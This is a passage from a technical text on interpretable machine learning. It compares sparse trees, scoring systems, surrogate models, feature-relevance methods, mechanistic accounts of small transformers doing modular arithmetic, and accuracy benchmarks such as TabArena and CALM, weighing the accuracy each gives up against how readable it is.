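A good small model is often harder to find than a good large one. The usual tree algorithms choose one split at a time and never go back to correct a bad one. GOSDT, a newer algorithm, searches for the tree that minimises

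share of rows misclassified + C × number of leaves

With C = 0.01, an extra leaf is justified only if it corrects the predictions for more than 1% of the rows. On Monk 2, a classic benchmark data set, the standard algorithm CART produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69% of the test rows correctly. GOSDT's tree had 9 leaves and classified 73% correctly.

Scoring systems have a similar problem, because rounding the weights of an ordinary linear model can ruin it. Twenty features with a weight of 0.25 each can together add 5 to a prediction, but each weight rounds to zero. The RiskSLIM algorithm searches directly for good whole-number weights. Hospitals use one of the scores it produced, 2HELPS2B, to make treatment decisions in intensive care.

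### Should small models replace black boxes?

Rudin and colleagues argue that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions whenever possible, instead of explaining black boxes. If an explanation sometimes differs from the model, a user who sees an odd result cannot tell which of the two is wrong. An explanation that always matched the model would make the black box unnecessary. They also expect a simple model of equal accuracy to exist for many problems, because the set of nearly equally accurate models, called the Rashomon set, is often large. Their main example is the COMPAS score, which can require more than 130 inputs, any of which could be mistyped. They say it appears no more accurate than a very sparse tree that uses a couple of features.

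The first part of this argument works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. An effect curve can correctly show a feature's average effect even though it can't replace the model. An exact functional ANOVA with a million terms always matches the model but is no easier to read than the model itself.

There is also no guarantee that an accurate simple model exists. On the bike data, for example, linear regression had three and a half times the error of XGBoost. Rudin and colleagues concede that extremely small models nearly always lose some accuracy, and that neural networks do better on images, sound and text. For images they recommend networks designed to show how they reach a prediction, since nobody would want a classifier that uses only a handful of pixels. They also cite a warning that people resist descriptions that seem too simple for a complex matter.

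A large Rashomon set also means the simple model an analyst publishes may be an arbitrary choice, as with the COMPAS models that disagreed about race. And the argument does not help an auditor who has to judge a model a company already uses, because a new tree trained on the same outcomes would describe the data rather than the company's model.

### Imitating a black box

A surrogate learns from the black box's answers instead of the real outcomes, as the distilled additive models in the previous section did. The approach goes back to the 1990s, and Craven and Shavlik published the best-known early version, TREPAN, in 1996. Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, summarise how it works:

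1. Add randomly generated rows to the training data.
2. Run the black box on all the rows and record its answers.
3. Grow a decision tree that predicts these answers, choosing splits that separate the answers well and bring the tree closer to the black box.

Each split in a decision tree divides the data. After five levels of even splits, a table of 1,000 rows leaves about 31 in each branch, too few to choose a sixth split reliably, so TREPAN can generate more rows and label them with the black box's predictions.

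For a model that sorts rows into classes, the usual measure of a surrogate is

fidelity = number of rows where the surrogate and the black box agree / number of rows

Accuracy has the same formula with the real outcomes in place of the black box's answers.

Like the uninterpreted variation ratio, fidelity is an average, so it can hide a group that the explanation describes badly. Suppose a black box rejects loan applications from employees who earn less than $30,000 and from self-employed people who earn less than $60,000. An analyst imitates it with a single income cut-off. The best cut-off is $30,000 if employees far outnumber the self-employed at every income above that. Suppose also that 150 of 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and 100 of those earn between $30,000 and $60,000. The analyst's cut-off then matches the black box for 90% of all applicants but only a third of the self-employed.

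| Group | Applicants | Same answer | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 850 | 850 | 100% |
| Self-employed | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

In all 100 errors, the tree approves self-employed people whom the black box rejects, so a reader would conclude that the lender treats both groups alike. This is easy to fix here, because a tree with four leaves could split on employment first and then use the right income limit for each group. But the analyst would have to compute fidelity by group to find the problem.

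Fidelity should also be compared with a baseline. If a black box rejects 85% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone has a fidelity of 85%. Something similar may have happened when Setzu and colleagues built surrogates for a support vector machine, another black box, trained on census incomes. Three quite different surrogates, one of them an unprocessed set of 6,838 rules, all had a fidelity of exactly 0.854, which suggests that they gave nearly everyone the same answer.

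### Why a faithful tree grows too large

Each leaf of a tree covers a box of feature values and gives one answer for the whole box. A black box can draw its boundaries in any direction. Suppose it approves an application whenever income is greater than debt, with both spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase. At best, a tree with L leaves disagrees with the black box on a share 1/(2L) of the rows:

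| Fidelity | Leaves needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5 |
| 95% | 10 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 99.9% | 500 |

Halving the disagreement requires twice as many leaves. The number grows faster with more features because the boundary becomes a surface. For example, if approval depends on whether income exceeds the average of two kinds of debt, halving the disagreement requires about four times as many leaves. A reader of the 500-leaf tree would probably never guess the rule, even though it is only three words long.

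Surrogates of real models show the same growth. Setzu and colleagues compared several for a random forest trained on the census data, measuring fidelity on new rows:

| Surrogate | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 10 | 0.902 |
| Tree of limited depth | 26 | 0.935 |
| CPAR, which learns rules directly | 107 | 0.944 |
| Full tree | 926 | 0.959 |

The full tree has 93 times as many rules as GLocalX and still disagrees with the forest on 4% of the rows.

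### Merging local rules into global ones

GLocalX starts from local explanations. Another program first writes a rule for each of many single predictions, such as "deny if the applicant is at least 50 and an office clerk". GLocalX then merges the rules:

1. Find the two sets of rules that apply to the most similar groups of rows.
2. Where rules from both sets apply to a row and give the same answer, join them. This widens the conditions they share and drops the conditions that only one of them has. Joining the rule above with "deny if at least 40" gives "deny if at least 40".
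3. Where they give different answers, keep the rule with the higher fidelity and cut back the other one.
4. Accept the merged set if it improves a score that rewards fidelity and short rules. Repeat until no merge improves the score.
5. Keep only the rules with the highest fidelity.

The cut can remove too much. Suppose the better rule denies applicants who are at least 25 and ask for at least $10,000, and the other accepts applicants who are at least 20 and ask for more than $8,000. GLocalX trims each condition separately, so the second rule now covers only ages 20 to 25 and amounts from $8,000 to $10,000. Before the cut, only the second rule applied to a 40-year-old who asks for $9,000, so the rules didn't conflict. Now neither rule applies, and GLocalX gives such people the most common answer.

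Setzu and colleagues used merging to reduce 1,515 local rules for a random forest trained on COMPAS data to six, with a fidelity of about 0.86. To apply the six rules, a reader also needs to know how accurate each one is, because they can conflict. One predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will not reoffend, and another predicts that anyone whose past time in prison is below 8 will. A 30-year-old man with five prior offences and a past time in prison below 8 fits both, and the more accurate rule determines the prediction.

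Both rules are also the reverse of what one would expect. The defendants whom the rules predict will reoffend have 9.9 prior offences on average, so the printed rules probably have the labels swapped. Such a mistake is easy to notice in a list of six.

A surrogate can also be wrong about which features the black box uses. Rudin and colleagues say the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way about COMPAS. Race was important in ProPublica's approximation of the score, and the journalists concluded that the score itself depended on race beyond its link with age and criminal history. Concurvity makes such mistakes easy, because a surrogate can match the score while using different features.

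### Features that nearly settle the answer

A less ambitious explanation names a few features that together almost determine what the model will answer. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, measure how well a set K of features does this:

relevance(K) = probability that f gives the same answer for two random rows that have the same values for the features in K

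Suppose a model flags patients who both smoke and have high blood pressure, and all four combinations of smoking status and blood pressure status are equally common. If K contains only smoking, two non-smokers always get the same answer and two smokers get the same answer half the time, so the relevance is the average, 75%. The relevance is 62.5% if K is empty and 100% if it contains both features.

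Relevance is closely related to functional ANOVA. If the two answers are +1 and −1 and the features are independent, then

relevance(K) = ½ × (1 + constant² + variances of all terms that use only features in K)

In the example, the constant is −0.5 and the main effect of smoking has a variance of 0.25, so the formula gives ½ × (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.75, as before. The best set of k features is therefore the one whose main effects and interactions have the most variance.

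Checking every set of features takes too long when there are many. Koriche and Bounia write f as a sum of simple patterns, each a product of functions of single features, and search for the patterns with large weights. Their algorithm estimates the combined strength of a family of patterns and drops the family if it is weak. It then discards features that appear only in weak patterns and tries every set of up to k remaining features. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the chosen set is within ε of the best possible for its size. The analyst chooses δ and ε and only needs to be able to run the model.

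The search helps when features matter only in combination. A greedy algorithm adds the most useful feature first, but with the product x₁ × x₂ × x₃, on which the REPID tree failed earlier, no single feature or pair raises the relevance above 50%, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing. On hidden products of this kind, the new algorithm found the best set in all 130 runs, while the greedy one found it in 7 of 120.

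On real data, the new algorithm had only a small advantage over the greedy one. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine data sets with 8 to 20 yes/no features. The new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, and the greedy algorithm found it in 211. The greedy algorithm's worst result was 1.8 percentage points below the best, and it finished in a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took minutes.

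The guarantee was loose in these experiments. The experiments used an ε of 0.35, although an empty set already has a relevance of at least 50%, and a hundredth of the samples that the proof requires. The results were far better than the guaranteed level, so they are stronger evidence for the algorithm than the guarantee is.

For a network trained on COMPAS data, the best three features were being over 31, having more than two prior offences and being under 25, with a relevance of 86%. These three tests divide defendants into eight groups, and giving each group its most common prediction would match the network for between 86% and 93% of rows. But two of the eight groups contain people both over 31 and under 25. The algorithm counts these impossible people, as marginal averaging would, because it assumes that features are independent. The explanation also names only the features, so a reader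 would have to see the prediction for each group to learn whether prior offences raise or lower the predicted risk.

### Complete accounts of small networks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tried to work out everything that a small transformer does. They trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer and saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. It solved the task by rotation:

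1. It turns the numbers a and b into angles, w × a and w × b, and stores their sines and cosines. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency.
2. It combines them into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and chooses the c with the highest total.

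One frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. When the scores from all five frequencies are added with equal weights, that wrong answer gets 1.4 and the correct answer gets 5.

The formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the output scores with the formula also lowered the loss on test pairs. These results are strong evidence that the network uses this algorithm.

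Nanda and colleagues said they had fully reverse engineered the network, but they had not explained how its MLP produces the combined angles. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, filled this gap for a related network that adds modulo 59. Each neuron computes the area of one thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

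The integral runs over a full circle of angles φ, and k here stands for the whole factor w. Each neuron has its own φ. Yip and colleagues confirmed that the angle in a neuron's output weights is almost exactly twice the angle in its input weights, as the formula requires. They found the same structure in another 150 networks.

More recent work has extended the approach to multiplication. Networks trained to multiply had seemed to earlier researchers to use every frequency at once, which left no simple algorithm to describe. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the networks with the wrong set of frequencies. It explains how a one-layer transformer multiplies modulo 113 by turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. The network adds such exponents much as the earlier network added numbers.

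Each of these explanations depends on someone recognising the right mathematics. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extended the analysis to other group operations, notes that the original Fourier method is specific to modular addition. Most tasks people care about, such as continuing a sentence, have no known formula to look for.

### Guarantees over all inputs

A complete account of a model can support a claim about every possible input. With the sleep apnea score, anyone can verify that no man over 60 screens negative. For a black box, a test on a million patients could not establish this, because the next patient might be an exception. Effect curves could not establish it either, because they average over exceptions. An additive model without pair terms is fully described by its curves, so its highest possible score is the sum of its constant and the highest point of each curve.

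In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs of this kind to test explanations of neural networks. They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head gives every number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it and copies what it attends to, so the largest number dominates the output.

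A proof has to establish a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. For any part of the network left unexplained, the proof has to use the worst-case effect on accuracy. This is a much harsher test than mean ablation, which replaces that part's output with an average value.

| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the routes through the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
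| Also use the explanation of each route | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof separates which positions the head attends to, what it copies, and what bypasses it. It then only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because a network that gets those right must also get their mixtures right. The third proof needs even less computation, but its guarantee is weaker because the explanation is only approximately true. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, networks that fitted the explanation more closely received better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of any such explanation.

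The main obstacle is noise. If 100 unexplained contributions each equal +1 or −1 at random, their sum is usually around 10 in size, but a proof that includes no information about the signs has to allow for a sum of 100. These allowances multiply over several components, and some of the proofs that needed the least computation guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero for networks that are right 99.9% of the time.

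Yip and colleagues proved a meaningful limit on the error of their MLP without running all its inputs, so the method can handle more than attention. But a guarantee of average accuracy is weaker than the rule about men over 60. A proven accuracy of 95.3% still allows almost 800,000 wrong answers, and we can't tell from it which inputs the model gets wrong.

### How large a model each approach can handle

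| Approach | Size it has handled | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal sparse trees, as of 2021 | Thousands of rows and tens of yes/no features in about ten minutes | Search time often grows exponentially with the number of features |
| Optimal scoring systems, as of 2021 | Thousands of rows and tens of features within an hour | Each cut-off on a continuous feature adds another feature to the search |
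| Surrogates | Any model an analyst can run | For a neural network on COMPAS data, even a tree with 1,014 rules had a fidelity of only 0.789 |
| Small feature sets | Sets of five from 20 features in up to 41 minutes | Near 60 features, a run takes hours and the guarantee becomes trivial |
| Proofs from explanations | One-layer transformers on arithmetic and similar tasks | Unexplained noise makes the guarantees worthless |

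The surrogate in the table was trained on only 1,514 rows, so many of its rules must be based on just one or two people. Generating more rows, as TREPAN does, would probably raise its fidelity but would not make a thousand rules readable.

Complete explanations are the kind furthest from being achieved for models in common use. Even when Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model into subcomponents, the important ones alone performed only as well as a considerably weaker model.

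## What each approach costs in accuracy and in readers' understanding

A short tree or an additive model is easy to read, but it is useful only if it also predicts well. Such models match the accuracy of more complex ones on some data sets but not on others, though their supporters often say they lose no accuracy. An additive model with pairwise terms slightly outperformed a random forest on the pneumonia data, but it was clearly less accurate than XGBoost on the hourly bike rentals. A fair comparison needs many data sets and equal care in tuning each model.

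### Ratings on 51 data sets

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a public benchmark for comparisons of this kind that includes the Explainable Boosting Machine. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51, each a real prediction task with 500 to 250,000 training rows. They ran most models with their default settings and with 200 random alternatives, and the boosting machine's developers supplied the range of settings to try for it. Each of these models has three entries: default, tuned (the best single setting), and tuned and ensembled (a weighted average of models with different settings).

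The main score is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. A model beats another on a data set if its error there is lower. The ratings convert into expected win rates:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the model's, so a model rated 400 points below its opponent should win on one data set in eleven. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

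*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reprints the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026, with 99 entries. The table gives the ratings of the tuned and ensembled boosting machine, the tuned and ensembled XGBoost, and the highest-rated model, which is a tabular foundation model in every row. The formula gives the win rates.

| Data sets | Boosting machine | XGBoost | Best model | Boosting machine's expected wins against XGBoost | Against the best model |
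|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 51 | 1,254 | 1,359 | 1,957 | 35% | 1.7% |
| 38 classification | 1,302 | 1,365 | 1,929 | 41% | 2.6% |
| 13 regression | 1,150 | 1,444 | 2,395 | 16% | 0.1% |

On average, then, models with separable parts are less accurate. The boosting machine should lose to XGBoost on about two data sets in three, and to the best foundation model on almost every data set. Its gap to XGBoost is much wider in regression, where the target is a quantity such as a price, than in classification, where the error bars of the two ratings overlap. But the regression ratings come from only 13 data sets, and the boosting machine's error bar extends 190 points below its regression rating.

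Cheng and colleagues developed one of the ranked models, so these numbers are worth checking against TabArena's own leaderboard, which also changes as new models are added. The team has no obvious reason to favour XGBoost over the boosting machine, though. Erickson and colleagues disclose that several of TabArena's founders also helped develop models it ranks, including two foundation models.

### Winning often and winning by a lot

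An Elo rating depends on how often a model wins, not on the margin. The leaderboard also lists each model's average gap from the best model on each data set, which is 20.6% for the boosting machine, 17.8% for XGBoost and 4.4% for the best foundation model. Switching from the boosting machine to XGBoost would therefore close only about 3 of the 16 points between the boosting machine and the foundation model. The case that readable models lose little accuracy is fairly strong when they are compared with boosted trees, but it has become much weaker now that foundation models lead the ranking.

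Tuning also affects the comparison. With default settings, the boosting machine is rated 1,192 and XGBoost 1,209, an expected win rate of 47% for the boosting machine. It is slightly ahead in classification, at 1,245 to 1,225, but well behind in regression, at 1,043 to 1,212. Tuning and ensembling add 150 points to XGBoost's overall rating and only 63 to the boosting machine's. An analyst who would otherwise use XGBoost with default settings loses almost no accuracy by switching to the boosting machine on a typical classification task.

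A black box can also be less accurate than an interpretable model. The tuned and ensembled random forest, a black box, has a rating of 1,173, so the boosting machine should beat it on 61% of the data sets.

The boosting machine's rating of 1,254 is somewhat generous because it is for a weighted average of many boosting machines, which is harder to read than a single one. In regression, an average of additive models is still additive, because one can average their curves, but it has more surfaces if the models include different pairs of features. In classification, averaging the predicted probabilities would break the additive structure, because the log-odds of an average probability differ from the average of the log-odds. The tuned version without this ensembling has a rating of 1,220, and even that version averages models trained on different parts of the data.

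Average ratings can also hide a model's strength on particular data sets. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) added invented competitors to an earlier, 27-model version of the leaderboard. A competitor that came sixth on every data set took first place in the Elo ranking, while one that came first on more than half of the data sets and last on the rest did not reach the top ten. Elo ratings favor consistent models, so a model with a middling rating may be the best choice for a particular data set.

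Tschalzev and colleagues suggest testing, on each data set separately, whether the best model beats the others by more than chance. They compare two models' errors on the same repeated splits of the data with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the direction of each difference and the rank of its size. An analyst can compare an additive model with a black box in the same way. With only five splits, the one-sided test can reach the usual 5% level only if the black box has the lower error on all five. Missing that level does not prove that the models are equally good, as Tschalzev and colleagues acknowledge, because the test may have too little data to detect a real difference.

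### Where the accuracy goes

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports accuracy and error on 24 data sets for several models, including CALM, the model with several curves per feature. All models ran with fixed settings in five-fold cross-validation. A difference between two models counted only if it was larger than the typical variation between folds for the model that varied more.

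| CALM compared with | Classification: better / level / worse | Regression: better / level / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting machine without pairs | 3 / 7 / 0 | 8 / 6 / 0 |
| Boosting machine with pairs | 0 / 7 / 3 | 1 / 5 / 8 |
| XGBoost | 1 / 5 / 4 | 2 / 1 / 11 |

CALM never lost to the plain additive model under this rule, though the rule is lenient on small data sets. On records of 106 appendicitis patients, CALM's accuracy was 84.1% and the additive model's was 86.8%. This counts as a draw because CALM's accuracy typically varied by 9 percentage points between folds.

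The developers also calculate how much of the gap between the additive model and XGBoost CALM closes:

share closed = (additive model's error − CALM's error) / (additive model's error − XGBoost's error)

For the bike rentals, this is (100.2 − 62.4) / (100.2 − 39.4), or 62%. Among the data sets with a gap to close, the median is 37% in regression and 31% in classification. The middle half of the regression results ranges from 8% to 55%.

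The data sets without a gap are the best evidence for the view that readable models often cost nothing. XGBoost clearly beat the plain additive model on 12 of 14 regression data sets, but on only 5 of 10 classification data sets. A few results show the range:

| Data | Measure | Additive, no pairs | CALM | Additive, with pairs | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Accuracy | 68.3% | 67.8% | 68.4% | 66.4% |
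| Census incomes | Accuracy | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Customer churn | Accuracy | 88.7% | 95.8% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| Phonemes (speech sounds) | Accuracy | 82.7% | 84.9% | 87.0% | 90.0% |
| Airfoil noise | Error | 4.54 | 3.05 | 2.05 | 1.54 |

On the COMPAS data, the simplest model was slightly more accurate than XGBoost, so using a black box there would not improve accuracy. On the churn data, the plain additive model was seven points worse, but CALM and the additive model with pairwise interactions recovered nearly all of the difference. The airfoil data seem to contain interactions that neither captures fully.

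With feature pairs included, the boosting machine came within about one percentage point of XGBoost, or exceeded it, on nine of the ten classification data sets. In regression, its error was at most about 12% higher than XGBoost's on ten of the fourteen data sets, but 33% to 78% higher on the other four. An average would hide this split, and most of the dispute over accuracy arises because people have different kinds of data sets in mind.

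The difference between the two kinds of task is probably due to how they are scored. If a model predicts a risk of 60% for a patient whose true risk is 80%, both figures are above a 50% cut-off, so the accuracy does not change. An error of the same relative size in a predicted price counts in full. An additive model can therefore misjudge an interaction in a classification task without losing accuracy, although its probabilities will be wrong. For uses that depend on the probabilities themselves, such as setting insurance premiums, a measure that counts these errors is a better basis for comparing models.

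These comparisons have weaknesses too. CALM's own developers ran them. They did not tune XGBoost, so its lead over the readable models might grow with tuning, as it does in TabArena. Four of the 24 data sets leave fewer than 500 rows for training, below TabArena's minimum.

### The price of extra curves

Deeper trees of conditions can make CALM more accurate, but each level can double the number of curves per feature. On the bike data, the first levels bring most of the benefit:

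| Depth of conditions | Most curves per feature | Error | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain additive model) | 1 | 100.2 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.7 | 43% |
| 2 | 4 | 62.4 | 62% |
| 3 | 8 | 56.7 | 71% |
| 4 | 16 | 52.5 | 78% |
| 5 | 32 | 49.7 | 83% |
| 6 | 64 | 48.7 | 85% |

At depth four, CALM is more accurate than the boosting machine with ten surfaces, which has an error of 54.8, but a reader may have to read 16 curves for a single feature. Increasing CALM's depth from one to two lowers its error by 11.3, while increasing it from five to six lowers the error by 1.0.

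On census incomes, accuracy stays at about 87% as depth increases from one to six, while the number of interactions in the model grows from 4 to 20. An analyst should therefore add one level at a time and stop when the error on held-out data no longer falls noticeably.

Simpler models also let a reader answer by eye some questions that require computation in a more accurate model. Suppose an auditor asks whether predicted rentals always fall from each hour to the next between 6 and 11 pm. In the CALM of depth one, they do for every row, because both of the hour's curves fall over that range and no other feature switches curves within it. In the boosting machine with pairs, predicted rentals fall every hour on 97% of working days and 78% of days off. To find this out, CALM's developers had to run all 17,379 rows through eight separate terms.

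However, the firm answer only describes the model. The boosting machine with pairs predicts rentals more accurately than the CALM, so some of its exceptions may be evenings when rentals really did rise. The CALM is easier to audit partly because it cannot represent such evenings.

The same reasoning applies to checking that predictions never fall as a feature rises, which a lender might require for income. In a plain additive model, a reader checks a single curve. In a CALM, it is enough that every curve for the feature rises and every jump marked on its plot goes up. In a model with pairwise terms, a reader would have to check the feature's curve together with each of its surfaces, row by row.

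### How well people read the curves

A model can be exactly additive and people may still misread its plots. CALM's developers tested this in an online study with 25 volunteers, 13 of whom described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning. The participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects predicted bike rentals. They answered once with CALM's curves and once with the plots of an additive model with pairs, a curve and several heatmaps. (A heatmap shows the surface for two features as a grid of colours.)

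With CALM's curves, 54% of the answers were right, and with the heatmaps 34%. These percentages cover only two questions, so they correspond to 27 and 17 correct answers out of 50. Converting the other published percentages in the same way gives the following counts, the last row by subtraction:

| | CALM's curves | Curve and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| How long it takes for the prediction to fall by 50 rentals | 10 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
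| A second question on how the prediction changes with the hour | 17 of 25 | 14 of 25 |
| Both questions, 13 advanced or expert participants | 17 of 26 | 8 of 26 |
| Both questions, 12 other participants | 10 of 24 | 9 of 24 |

Most of the advantage comes from the first question, and nearly all of it from the more experienced participants. The developers point out that experts did better with curves even though they are used to heatmaps, which is a good argument for using CALM with specialists. But the less experienced participants did about equally badly with both kinds of plot. With so few answers this could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that single curves make a model clear to everybody.

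The order of the tasks makes the comparison harder to interpret. All participants saw CALM first, after instructions on how to read its plots and five practice questions about a simulated model. They then saw the heatmaps, with no further practice questions. The results may favour CALM because of this practice, and because participants may have been more tired by the time they reached the heatmaps. But they also knew the bike data by then, which may have helped them with the heatmaps. A fairer design would have shown half of the participants the heatmaps first.

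The questions probably also favoured CALM, since both were about how a prediction changes as one feature changes, which CALM's plots are designed to show. A heatmap might be better for finding which combination of hour and temperature brings the most rentals.

Even with CALM's curves, participants got almost half of the answers wrong, although they had answered 83% of the practice questions correctly. The questions were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the drop suggests that plots of a real model are considerably harder to read than plots of a tidy simulated one. Participants also rated CALM as easier to use and felt more confident with it. Greater confidence is of doubtful benefit when so many answers are wrong. A study that recorded confidence for each answer could test whether people know when they have misread a plot.

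The CALM paper cites other studies in which clinicians and data scientists misread the plots of additive models, with and without pairwise terms. It also cites *COGAM* (2020), by Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, to support the point that plots take more effort to read as the number of curves and kinks grows. The added effort is a reason to prefer smooth curves to the many small steps of a boosting machine when the two are about equally accurate. It also counts against the deeper versions of CALM, whose extra accuracy comes from extra curves.

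None of this shows whether people understand a model better through its parts than as a whole. The CALM study compared two ways of showing parts and did not include a short tree or a scoring system. Testing Molnar's argument about the limits of memory would require a study that gives some readers the parts and others a small complete model of equal accuracy. The study should also measure decisions, because the most important mistake in practice is failing to notice when the model is wrong about a particular case, and a doctor who can read a curve correctly may still make that mistake with her patient.

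### Choosing an explanation for the question

An analyst who is free to choose the model can first train an additive model, an additive model with pairwise interactions, and a black box on the same splits of the data. If the plain additive model is about as accurate as the black box, there is little reason to use anything else, because its curves describe it completely. If it is clearly less accurate, adding pairwise interactions or CALM's conditions may close most of the gap. If they don't, the analyst has to decide whether the black box's extra accuracy is worth having only a partial explanation of the model.

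The right explanation depends on the question. Some questions require more than one, because an explanation of a single prediction can suggest a fault that only a test on many rows can confirm.

| Question | Explanation | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| How does one feature affect the predictions? | Part: an effect curve, or one curve per region if the effect differs between rows | Spread of the individual curves, correlated features, and the share of variance left unexplained |
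| Do two features act jointly? | Part: a surface for the pair, or separate curves under simple conditions | Whether the interaction remains on new rows and on the scale that matters |
| Does a rule hold for every possible input? | Whole: a scoring system, a short tree, or all the curves of an additive model without pairs | That the explanation is the model itself, since a surrogate or an average curve can hide exceptions |
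| How can someone repair a harmful pattern? | Part: an edited curve in an additive model | Whether correlated features still carry the same effect, and how accuracy changes for the people concerned |
| Why did this person get this prediction? | Local: the terms of an additive model for that row, or Shapley values for a black box | The averaging rule, and how far the explanation holds for similar people |
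| Where might a fault in the model come from? | Local explanations of several wrong predictions, then the effect curve of the feature they point to | Whether the errors disappear after a change to that feature or to the training data |
| Which component of a neural network produces a behaviour? | Part: ablation or patching of components | Whether other components compensate, and whether the result holds on new inputs |
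| Can people apply the model by hand? | Whole: a scoring system or a short list of rules | Accuracy compared with a black box on the same splits |
| What would happen if someone changed the feature in the real world? | An experiment, or an effect curve together with a causal diagram | Common causes missing from the data, and features that the change would also affect |
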